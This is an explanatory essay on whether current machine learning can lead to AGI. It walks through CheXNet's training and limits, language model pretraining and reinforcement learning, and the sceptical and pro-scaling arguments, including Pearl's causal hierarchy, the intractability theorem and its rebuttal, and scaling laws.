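# Does Current Machine Learning Lead to Artificial General Intelligence?

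## What a diagnostic image classifier does and what general intelligence would require

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. The machine-learning systems that hospitals and shops have used for years each do one job, such as finding pneumonia on a chest X-ray or predicting next month's sales. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do many jobs using much the same mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether that mathematics can lead to AGI. Following one small system from start to finish makes the disagreement easier to understand.

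### How a network learns to label X-rays

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a network of the same name that takes one frontal chest X-ray and returns the probability that the patient has pneumonia. The network was trained by supervised learning, which means learning from examples paired with answers. The examples came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal X-rays of 30,805 patients, with labels for up to 14 chest diseases. The collection's makers used software to extract the disease names from written radiology reports, rather than having doctors label the images afresh, so the answers used in training are a program's reading of what radiologists wrote.

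The network performs a long series of arithmetic operations. The X-ray goes in as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, combines the products and passes the results on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the early layers of image networks usually come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into larger patterns. No one programs the early layers to detect edges. CheXNet has 121 layers ("deep" learning refers to having many layers), and the last one produces a single number between 0 and 1.

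Training needs a measure of how wrong that number is, which researchers call the loss. CheXNet's loss for one image is

L = −w₊ · y · log p − w₋ · (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

Here p is the network's probability of pneumonia and y is the label, 1 for pneumonia and 0 for none, so only one of the two terms counts for any image. Without the factors w₊ and w₋, the loss for an X-ray labeled 1 is 0.105 if the network outputs 0.9 and 2.303, about 22 times as much, if it outputs 0.1. The loss therefore penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The two factors correct for the rarity of pneumonia in the training images, where w₊ is the share of images without pneumonia and w₋ is the share with it. Without them, a network could achieve quite a low loss by giving every image a low probability of pneumonia.

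For each batch of 16 images, backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. Each weight then moves slightly in the direction that should lower the loss. Training repeats this step many times. Rajpurkar and colleagues started with the weights of a network already trained to classify everyday photographs, and replaced its last layer.

A network this large can memorise its examples, so a low loss on the training images proves little. For the pneumonia task, the researchers used 98,637 images for training, 6,351 for validation and 420 for the final test. No patient appeared in more than one group, since the network might otherwise do well by recognising a ribcage from the training images. The researchers used the validation images to decide when to reduce the training step size and which version of the network to keep. They used the test images for neither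 training nor these decisions. The test measures generalisation, meaning performance on cases outside the training data. Four radiologists labelled the same 420 images, and the network scored above their average, but this does not establish its clinical value.

### What the finished network can and cannot do

CheXNet gives a probability of pneumonia, and a further calculation on its last layers produces a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to that probability. It cannot take symptoms such as a cough as input. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that fever and cough, together with an abnormality on the X-ray, would justify a reading of pneumonia over a less specific term, but neither the network nor the radiologists in their comparison had the patient's history. A doctor also cannot ask CheXNet how old the patient is or what to do next.

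To cover all 14 diseases, the researchers replaced the last layer with one that had 14 outputs, changed the loss to a sum over the 14, and trained on labels for each disease. This was modest work, but people had to do it, and they needed labels for every new disease.

The network also cannot reject an image that isn't a chest X-ray. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, retrained the CheXNet design with a fifteenth output for "no finding" and then fed it X-rays of hands, arms and other body parts. It classified all of them as lung disease, partly because it had no output for "not a chest" and no rule for rejecting an image. When the researchers treated a low top raw score as a sign of an unfamiliar image, they could separate chests from other body parts at 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then added 3,088 images to the training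 set, half of them X-rays of other body parts and half ordinary photographs, and trained the network to output zero for every label on those images. Separation rose to 0.999. The weakness was easy to fix, but only once someone had anticipated that the network might be given such images.

### From labelled images to text

A large language model is also a neural network, and its training also lowers a loss by adjusting weights. The difference lies in where the answers come from. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network gives a probability to each possible next token. The text already contains the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes each token as the label for the tokens before it, so nobody has to label anything by hand. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), training makes the following sum as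 large as possible over every position t in a text:

Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This is CheXNet's loss with the sign flipped and without the correction factors. The penalty still depends on how much probability the network gave to the right answer, but the possible answers are now a whole vocabulary instead of yes and no.

This broad first stage is called pretraining. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) is a useful example because the company published its training method. The model has 550 billion weights, and NVIDIA pretrained it on 20 trillion tokens from sources including web pages, computer code, mathematics, legal documents and academic writing. It has 108 layers, fewer than CheXNet, so depth is not what sets it apart.

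A newly pretrained network has learned to continue text, not to answer questions, so developers train it on curated pairs of instructions and good responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces answers, and a score for each answer determines how its weights change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the version that relies on human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to predict which answer people prefer. Training then shifts the language model's weights towards answers that the reward model rates highly, under a constraint that keeps the model close to where it started. For mathematics or code, a program that checks the result can replace the reward model.

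CheXNet's training set was complete before training began, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning generates training data through its own attempts at problems. It can therefore improve on problems for which nobody has written a solution, as long as its results can be scored. Developers have used this method to train models that write out intermediate steps before answering, and much of the recent improvement in mathematics and coding comes from this training.

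NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra this way on a mix of reasoning, coding, safety, chat and agent tasks. It also trained more than ten specialist models and used them as teachers to guide the general model, token by token, on text the general model had generated. Some of Nemotron 3 Ultra's breadth therefore came from narrower systems.

An agent is a language model running in a loop with other software, called the harness. The harness gives the model a goal, runs the web searches or programs the model writes, returns the results and keeps notes. The model then produces the next step. This makes it harder to say exactly what is being tested. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, but concede that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

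### Why one model can take on many tasks

CheXNet's last layer fixes its task, whereas a user can change a language model's task by typing a different request. A user can give the same chest X-ray to a language model that accepts images and ask whether it shows signs of pneumonia, then ask for a letter to the patient in Spanish, then ask whether the image shows a chest at all. The user doesn't have to replace a layer or collect labels between requests, though the answers may be bad.

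It is less obvious why predicting text should teach a network anything useful about lungs. Suppose a report in the training data mentions fever, a cough and a white patch low in the left lung, then continues "consistent with pneumonia". A network that puts most of its probability on "pneumonia" after "consistent with" has a lower loss than one that spreads it over the dictionary. The same holds for predicting the next line of a program or the last step of a proof. The usual explanation is that, over trillions of tokens, the network lowers its loss by learning regularities that help it predict many kinds of text, and fine-tuning then makes them available on request. People disagree about how far such regularities amount to understanding.

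This kind of breadth complicates testing. NVIDIA generated practice questions modelled on the training portions of public benchmarks, without using the test portions. In a trial on a related model, adding these questions raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. The gain may reflect greater knowledge, familiarity with the type of question, or both, and the score alone is not enough to tell.

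### Applied AI and AGI

CheXNet is applied AI, or narrow AI, which people build and test for one task or a small family of tasks. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure such systems when the context or task changes slightly. CheXNet, for example, needed a new last layer to detect thirteen more diseases and another round of training to work on knee images.

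Burnell and colleagues trace the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, who coined it independently in 2001. Here, AGI means a machine with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) is a little more exact, requiring the machine to at least match a well-educated adult in both versatility and proficiency. Other definitions differ over which tasks count and whom to compare the machine with.

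"Breadth" might include the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues list, drawing on psychology and neuroscience. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (of speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. CheXNet has a small part of perception. It does not keep learning, because its weights stopped changing when training ended. A language model covers much more of the list, but its weights also normally stay fixed while people use it, and it is debatable whether using new information well within a conversation counts as learning.

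### Breadth and level of skill

A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster and more reliably than any person, so its skill is superhuman but very narrow. Breadth and level of skill are separate measures, and Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, combined them in a grid. They don't count calculators as AI, so their example of superhuman narrow AI is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. The examples below are from their grid, and the ratings date from September 2023.

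| Level of skill | Threshold | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri | none |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | grammar checkers | none |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue | none |
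| Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold | none |

To reach a level in the right-hand column, a system has to meet the threshold on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues therefore rated ChatGPT only "Emerging", the lowest level in the table, in 2023, even though they judged the leading language models already competent at short essays and simple code. Language models have improved a great deal since, so the column does not show current ratings.

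Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have objected that the grid has only two columns. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they would grade generality in five steps, by the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. Their scale seems better for present purposes, since a language model that drafts contracts and debugs software is clearly broader than CheXNet, whether or not it is general.

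A system can reach the highest level of skill without gaining any breadth. A network that outperformed every radiologist in the world at finding pneumonia would still be narrow AI, in the same category as AlphaFold.

### The dispute

Nearly everyone would call CheXNet narrow, but people disagree about what its success, and the success of much broader systems made from similar parts, implies for AGI. They dispute whether success on narrow tasks counts as progress towards AGI, whether current methods can achieve it, and whether researchers have neglected a better approach.

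There are four main positions on these questions. The first is that applied machine learning is a separate enterprise that makes valuable products, but whose successes are poor evidence of progress towards general intelligence. Many researchers instead hold that the methods behind today's language models do lead to general intelligence, given more computation and further training. A third position, rooted in cognitive science, treats human thought as the weighing of hypotheses by Bayes' rule, a formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Its supporters think this approach is more promising and that industry money has pushed it aside. Others would keep the neural networks but think they need added components, such as explicit rules or an internal model of how the world behaves.

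## The case that applied machine learning is a separate enterprise

Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that people use the name "artificial intelligence" for several different projects and then mistake success in one for success in another. *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (2018) distinguishes three. Human-imitative AI is the 1950s ambition to build a machine that thinks as people do. Intelligence augmentation uses computation and data to extend human abilities, as a search engine extends memory. Intelligent infrastructure connects computers, data and physical things to support services such as transport, medicine or finance. CheXNet would count as augmentation, and a hospital network that tracked scans, machines and outcomes would count as infrastructure.

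Jordan's main example is a prenatal ultrasound. A geneticist saw white spots around the heart of the fetus, a marker for Down syndrome, and told Jordan and his wife that the risk was now 1 in 20. The test that could settle the question had a roughly 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus. Jordan looked up the research behind the marker and found a British study from a decade earlier, done on a lower-resolution machine. The spots could be noise that the older machine was too coarse to show. When he said so, the geneticist remembered that diagnoses had gone up a few years before, when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the test and had a healthy daughter. Jordan argues that the hospital needed a system that recorded where a finding came from and checked whether it still held on different equipment, rather than a machine that thinks like a doctor.

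He concludes that success at imitating people is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving problems like this one. He also gives the example of self-driving cars, where a good system might resemble air traffic control more than a collection of artificial drivers. Even backpropagation, the method used to train CheXNet, has roots in the control theory of the 1950s and 1960s, and engineers used an early form of it to plan the thrust of the Apollo spacecraft.

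This is a good argument about priorities. It shows that applied machine learning can flourish whether or not anyone builds a general intelligence. But it leaves open whether the methods will lead to one as a by-product, and the position needs a further argument to rule that out.

### The first-step fallacy

The Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation in the early 1950s, when programs could produce rough translations and many researchers expected good ones to follow. By 1960 he had decided that they would not. He gave the example of the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A reader knows that the pen is a playpen because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel saw no way to give a program all the knowledge of this kind that it would need.

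In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus credits Bar-Hillel with naming the first-step fallacy, the mistake of treating an early success as the first step towards full intelligence and therefore counting any improvement as progress towards it. Dreyfus points out that someone who climbs a hill should not conclude that he will reach the sky if he keeps going. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

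It is a fallacy to assume that early progress will lead to the final goal, but sometimes it does, and telling when requires some knowledge of the problem. Bar-Hillel's own example turned out not to be a permanent obstacle, since today's language models routinely read "pen" as a playpen in his story. He could fairly answer that this required replacing hand-written dictionaries and rules with networks trained on enormous amounts of text, and that further work on the 1950s methods would never have succeeded.

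*Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the Santa Fe Institute computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes four fallacies to try to explain why predictions about AI have so often been too optimistic. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Commentators called the chess computer Deep Blue a first step towards an AI revolution, and said similar things about IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the language model GPT-3. In Mitchell's view, researchers who assume such a continuum keep running into the problem of common sense, the mass of unstated knowledge about objects and people that Bar-Hillel's reader used without noticing.

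Her other fallacies help explain why the continuum looks plausible:

- People assume that what is hard for them is hard for a machine. Go is hard for people and charades is easy, but, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had noted, charades is much the harder game for a computer.
- Researchers name programs and tests after the abilities they hope for. A benchmark with "reading comprehension" in its title may measure something much thinner, and a high score then sounds like comprehension.
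- Many researchers treat intelligence as something that happens entirely in the brain, so that enough computation could reproduce it. Mitchell cites work in cognitive science that ties thought closely to the body, including emotion and the senses.

These arguments don't prove that the continuum doesn't exist. Mitchell's best evidence is historical, and past patterns may not continue. Her point about names is probably the most durable of the four, since it applies to broad systems as much as to narrow ones.

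### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gives a firmer, mathematical reason why some kinds of learning cannot answer some kinds of question. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning* (2018) sorts questions into three levels. Association concerns what seeing one thing tells us about another, such as how likely a patient is to recover given that she took a drug. Intervention concerns what would happen if someone acted, such as by giving the drug to everybody. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened to a particular patient if things had gone differently.

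Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half with a mild form of an illness and half with a severe form. The doctors gave a drug mostly to the severe cases.

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Severe | 240 of 400 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All | 330 of 500 (66%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

The bottom row holds the associations. Patients who took the drug recovered less often, and a network trained to predict recovery from treatment alone would learn exactly that. It would be right, too, as a prediction, because a patient on the drug is more likely to be a severe case. But the drug helps in both groups. To find out what would happen if doctors gave it to everyone, or to no one, we weight each group by its share of all patients. Pearl writes "do" for an action, to distinguish it from an observation:

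P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.75

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60

The drug raises the chance of recovery by 15 percentage points, although in the raw records the recovery rate is 6 points lower among patients who took it than among those who didn't.

A network could do this sum if the records included severity, but it would also need to know whether the sum was appropriate. If the doctors had instead assigned the drug by tossing a coin and judged severity a week later, and the drug itself was making people worse, every number in the table could be the same. The bottom row would then be the right comparison, the drug would lower recovery by 6 points, and weighting by severity would hide the harm. The same thousand records can support opposite advice, depending on a fact about causes that the table doesn't include.

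Counterfactual questions need still more. Suppose a perfect randomised trial finds that 75% of patients recover with a drug and 60% recover without it. If a patient took the drug and did not recover, we cannot tell from the trial whether she would have recovered without it, because two different possibilities produce the same results. The drug could rescue 15% of patients and harm nobody, in which case she would have stayed ill either way. Or it could rescue 40% and harm 25%, with the other 35% recovering regardless. In that case, everyone who took the drug and stayed ill was harmed by it, so she would have recovered without it.

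A system that learns only from passively collected records cannot work out the effects of actions without assumptions about what causes what, however many records it has and however large its network is. CheXNet learned this way, which is one reason a classifier of its type can pick up on signs of which hospital took the image instead of signs of disease.

The limit applies to any learner, though, including a person. People overcome it by acting, by running experiments and by listening to others who have done so, and a machine can do the same under Pearl's mathematics. A program that changes one line of code and runs the tests again has made an intervention. Agents built on language models do this routinely, and reinforcement learning also trains a model on the results of its own choices.

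A language model can also learn about causes by reading. A sentence such as "patients assigned the drug at random recovered more often" is passive data for the model, but it reports the result of an intervention. Pearl made much the same point in a 2023 interview with *Amstat News*, the magazine of the American Statistical Association. He said that language models train on text by people who already have causal models of the world, and can reflect some of that understanding without having seen the underlying data. A model can also learn how to experiment by reading about it. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained networks purely to imitate an expert who carried out experiments. When later allowed to act in new situations, the networks could experiment for themselves and use causal links that had not appeared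 in training.

A model might still repeat known causal claims without being able to work out new ones. This has to be tested, because it can't be deduced from Pearl's hierarchy.

### The intractability argument

A group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij has tried to prove with a theorem that machine learning cannot lead to artificial general intelligence. In their argument, a problem is "intractable" if no method can solve it in a realistic time once it gets large. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to finish in practice.

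The argument by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, makes several generous concessions to the engineer before reaching its conclusion:

1. Human thought is a form of computation, so there is some algorithm that produces human behaviour.
2. An imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can draw examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of up to n bits, with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. The examples contain no errors, and Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
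3. Dr. Ingenia wants a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a roughly human way. The bar is very low. The method only has to succeed with some non-negligible probability, and the program only has to do slightly better than random choice.
4. A different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, is intractable. It supplies examples labelled 0 or 1 and a promise that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.
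5. A fast method for Dr. Ingenia's problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. One would feed it the labelled examples, run it several times, and test each resulting program on fresh examples. If the best program clearly beat guessing, the answer would be "perfect", and otherwise "chance".
6. Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method, so Dr. Ingenia's problem has none either.

In symbols, with B for all possible behaviours and Bₛ for those that a person might show in situation s, the bar in step 3 is

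Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the success rate of random choice. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. For example, with two possible behaviours, one of them human, and a margin of 1/n, a program facing situations described by 100 bits would need to be right 51% of the time.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system built in the next few decades is at best a "decoy", which looks human in casual use but fails under careful testing. They also apply the result to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They rule out building a mind piece by piece too, arguing that anyone who could quickly learn the parts and join them would have a fast way of making the whole.

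### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks that D changes between steps 2 and 5 of the proof, from the distribution of human behaviour to any distribution that a fast program can generate (*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, 2024). Step 5 feeds the learning method whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and a method could work very well on human behaviour but fail on those examples.

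The difference matters because human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and photographs of the world contain edges, surfaces and objects. An arbitrary distribution may have no structure that a learner could find. For example, its labels might come from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data in a way that is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse.

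To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no network can learn to classify ImageNet, which networks have done since 2012. It would also show that no program can learn to tell dark images from bright ones. Substituting chest X-ray labels would likewise imply that CheXNet is impossible.

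The proof is sound if it is read as requiring a learning method that works "regardless of the distribution", as the paper's appendix does. But then the theorem is about a machine that can learn anything, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that, under standard assumptions, no fast learner can do that. Humans can't do it either, so a machine doesn't need this ability to match them.

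Guerzhoy also considers how someone might repair the proof. One way would be to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn, but no such definition exists. Another would be to find a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable, such as a person working through a scrambling procedure on paper. But learning may become easy if the training data include the intermediate steps, and the task becomes artificial if they are left out. Any repair would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a kind of network to find some patterns more readily than others. Networks with the right bias for images, for example, learn from photographs far better than a blind search would.

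The objection seems to me decisive against the conclusion about human-level AI, and language models themselves supply a further reason to think so.

For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the behaviour is the next word a person wrote. A random choice from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens would almost never be right, and trained models do far better on long and varied passages. Van Rooij and colleagues extend their claim to language on its own, so a defender of the theorem can't set this result aside because text is only part of human behaviour. A better reply is that success on passages of today's lengths doesn't prove success at every length. That is true, but it gives no reason to expect failure at the lengths people deal with.

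Even a repaired theorem might not apply to AGI in the sense of breadth. It would concern machines that behave as people do, whereas breadth requires only that a machine can do what people can do. A system that proved mathematical theorems in a completely nonhuman way would fail Dr. Ingenia's test but still count towards breadth.

A more modest version of the argument survives. Anyone who calls AGI inevitable needs some reason to think that the search for it will finish in a realistic time, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved it will. He has shown only that the theorem leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable.

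### The argument since general-purpose models appeared

Much of this case took shape when machine learning's typical successes were systems that did one task, such as CheXNet or a Go program. People could easily argue then that skill at one task is no evidence of breadth. Language models already have some kind of breadth, so anyone who still holds this position has to explain why that breadth is the wrong kind or why it will stop short of general intelligence.

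Jordan has mostly kept his original position. In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025), he argues that individual human cognition is a poor standard for judging the technology, because much of human intelligence is social and cultural. He would rather have engineers combine machine learning with economics and statistics to design systems that serve many people with different interests. This is a view about what is worth building, so better language models don't refute it, and it offers little evidence about whether they could become general.

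Mitchell returned to the subject in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024). People in AI commonly see intelligence as a general capacity that more computation can increase, she writes, while many who study human and animal intelligence see it as specialised and closely tied to a body and a society. She thinks long-term scientific work will have to settle the matter, a more open position than flatly denying the continuum.

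In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest repeated that current systems are decoys and wrote that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. They rely on the 2024 theorem for this and do not address Guerzhoy's objection. A footnote allows that a system may mimic or predict human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", but denies that it could do so across domains. Whether this distinction holds for general-purpose models depends largely on how many such tasks one system can handle before it counts as performing across domains. Radboud University's announcement of the paper, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, quotes van Rooij as saying that companies "won't even be able to get close", whatever resources they spend.

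Some sceptics go further and say that no kind of computation could produce AGI. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because producing it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. One standard objection is that brains are physical and computers can simulate physical systems. Another appeals to the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough network can approximate any function in a very wide class as closely as one likes. Those theorems guarantee only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them, so the sceptic can resist this second objection. But the sceptic's argument also depends on the premise that a machine must model a human mind to match its abilities. Chess programs beat every human player without modelling one, and the sceptic would need a separate argument to show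 that general ability is different.

Many of these disputes involve the gap between what a network could represent and what it can learn. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the limit they invoke and finds that a surprising number concern learnability. It counts Pearl's argument among them because Pearl doubts that a network would acquire a causal model from the data available, but gives no reason why it could not contain one. Guerzhoy also points out that evolution produced human-level language. If no physical process could tractably do so, then either a widely believed conjecture about hard problems is false or something fantastically unlikely happened on Earth. This doesn't show that training on text will succeed, since evolution had billions of years and used a different process. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone ever builds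 a system with human-level language, they will do it before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

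## The case that current methods lead to general intelligence

Researchers who expect today's methods to reach general intelligence have no proof, but they cite two patterns. Simple methods with more computation have repeatedly beaten cleverer ones, and neural networks improve in a regular, measurable way as they grow. Since autumn 2026, these researchers have also cited new mathematics.

### The bitter lesson

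Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the historical argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation have outperformed methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin. In his account, most researchers add knowledge because it is one of the few ways to improve a program on a computer of fixed power. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over slightly more time than a typical project lasts, methods that can use much more of it overtake the others.

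Sutton's first example in *The Bitter Lesson* is chess. Most computer chess researchers had tried to capture how strong players understand a position, and they were dismayed when massive, deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A similar thing happened in Go about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search because the game has so many possible moves, but the programs that finally won combined search with learning from games against themselves.

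In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs that contained hand-written knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, researchers used to design detectors for edges and other features by hand. Convolutional networks, such as CheXNet, learn their own features and do better.

Sutton identifies two kinds of method, search and learning, that seem to keep improving as computation grows. He wants "AI agents that can discover like we can", with researchers building in only the means of discovery and leaving the system to find out what the world is like.

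The record is a good reason not to rely on hand-written knowledge, but the methods that replaced it still used human ideas. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that convolutional networks succeed partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in an image. The successful programs Sutton cites were also narrow. A chess program that searches deeply still only plays chess, so his examples show which methods tend to win at a task, but not why one of them would become general. Sutton has since criticised language models for learning from human text instead of their own experience.

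### Scaling laws

Jared Kaplan and colleagues put numbers on the benefit of computation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, the average penalty for predicting the next token badly, on text outside the training data. When they spent the computation in the most efficient way they could find, the loss followed a power law:

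L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is the amount of computation used in training and C₀ is a constant. Using ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.891, a drop of about 11%. Using a hundred times as much cuts it by about 21%. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computation.

These are steeply diminishing returns, but their regularity impressed people. Some of the trends held over a range of more than ten million to one. A developer could train small models, extend the trend line and estimate how well a large model would predict text before paying to train it.

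The best way to spend the computation turned out to be different from what Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. They had favoured making models much larger while adding training text more slowly. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. One of their fits separates the two:

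L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The first term is a floor. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is never fully predictable. The other terms are the penalties for having a limited model and limited data. Google DeepMind tested the finding with two models, Gopher and Chinchilla, that used roughly the same amount of computation, and the formula gives these predictions for them:

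| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Penalty for limited size | Penalty for limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. Chinchilla, a quarter as large, did better on a wide range of tests, including an exam covering 57 subjects.

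The numbers in both laws depend on the training method and the training text, so a better method or better data can change them.

### Why a lower loss does not guarantee an ability

The loss is an average over all tokens, and the tokens that matter for a given ability may be rare. Suppose a proof is 1,000 tokens long and the one step that takes insight depends on a single token. If the probability a model assigns to that token rises from 1% to 90%, the loss on that token falls from 4.61 to 0.11, but the average loss over the proof falls by only 0.0045. Predicting punctuation and stock phrases slightly better could easily lower the average by more.

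Long tasks add a second complication, because small, steady gains on each step can look like the sudden arrival of an ability. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. In a remark quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

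The scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict, which does not by itself show how intelligent it will be. Supporters need a reason to think that better prediction brings other abilities with it.

### What predicting text requires

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used the example of a detective novel in which the detective names the murderer on the last page. To predict that name well, a system has to have made some sense of the plot, the clues and the characters' motives. Because the training text covers so many subjects, a model can't lower its loss very far by mastering just one.

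The same argument can be put in terms of compression. If a model gives a token probability p, an ideal code can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. A better predictor therefore makes a smaller file, and *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) shows that the pretraining loss is exactly the average number of bits per token. To compress text well, a model has to find the regularities that produced it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, takes this to be the source of the intelligence in current systems, and writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other techniques are ways of harnessing it.

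Some experimental evidence suggests that prediction learned on text carries over to other kinds of data. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress pieces of photographs and recorded speech. It shrank the images to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. It shrank the speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a format designed for audio. These figures leave out the size of Chinchilla itself, which makes it impractical for storing photographs, but the model was still finding patterns in kinds of data it had hardly trained on, if at all.

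Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that this kind of training had already produced generality. Unlike older systems, which did tasks their makers had chosen in advance, the new models could handle many topics, tasks and languages, more than one kind of input, and instructions for jobs nobody had planned for. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared them to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was weak by later standards but already general-purpose. Their claim is more about breadth than skill, and it is consistent with the "Emerging" rating that Morris and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same year.

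The argument from prediction is incomplete, though, because pretraining alone gives no obvious reason for a model to surpass the people who wrote its data. A good predictor of human writing also reproduces human errors, and the text may contain no correct answers to the hardest questions. Reinforcement learning provides such a reason, because the model can earn a reward for an answer that nobody has written down.

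### Pretraining in 2026

In 2025, many people said that pretraining had plateaued. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code kept out of training. It reports the loss as log-perplexity, the usual next-token loss averaged over tokens, in natural logarithms, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026).

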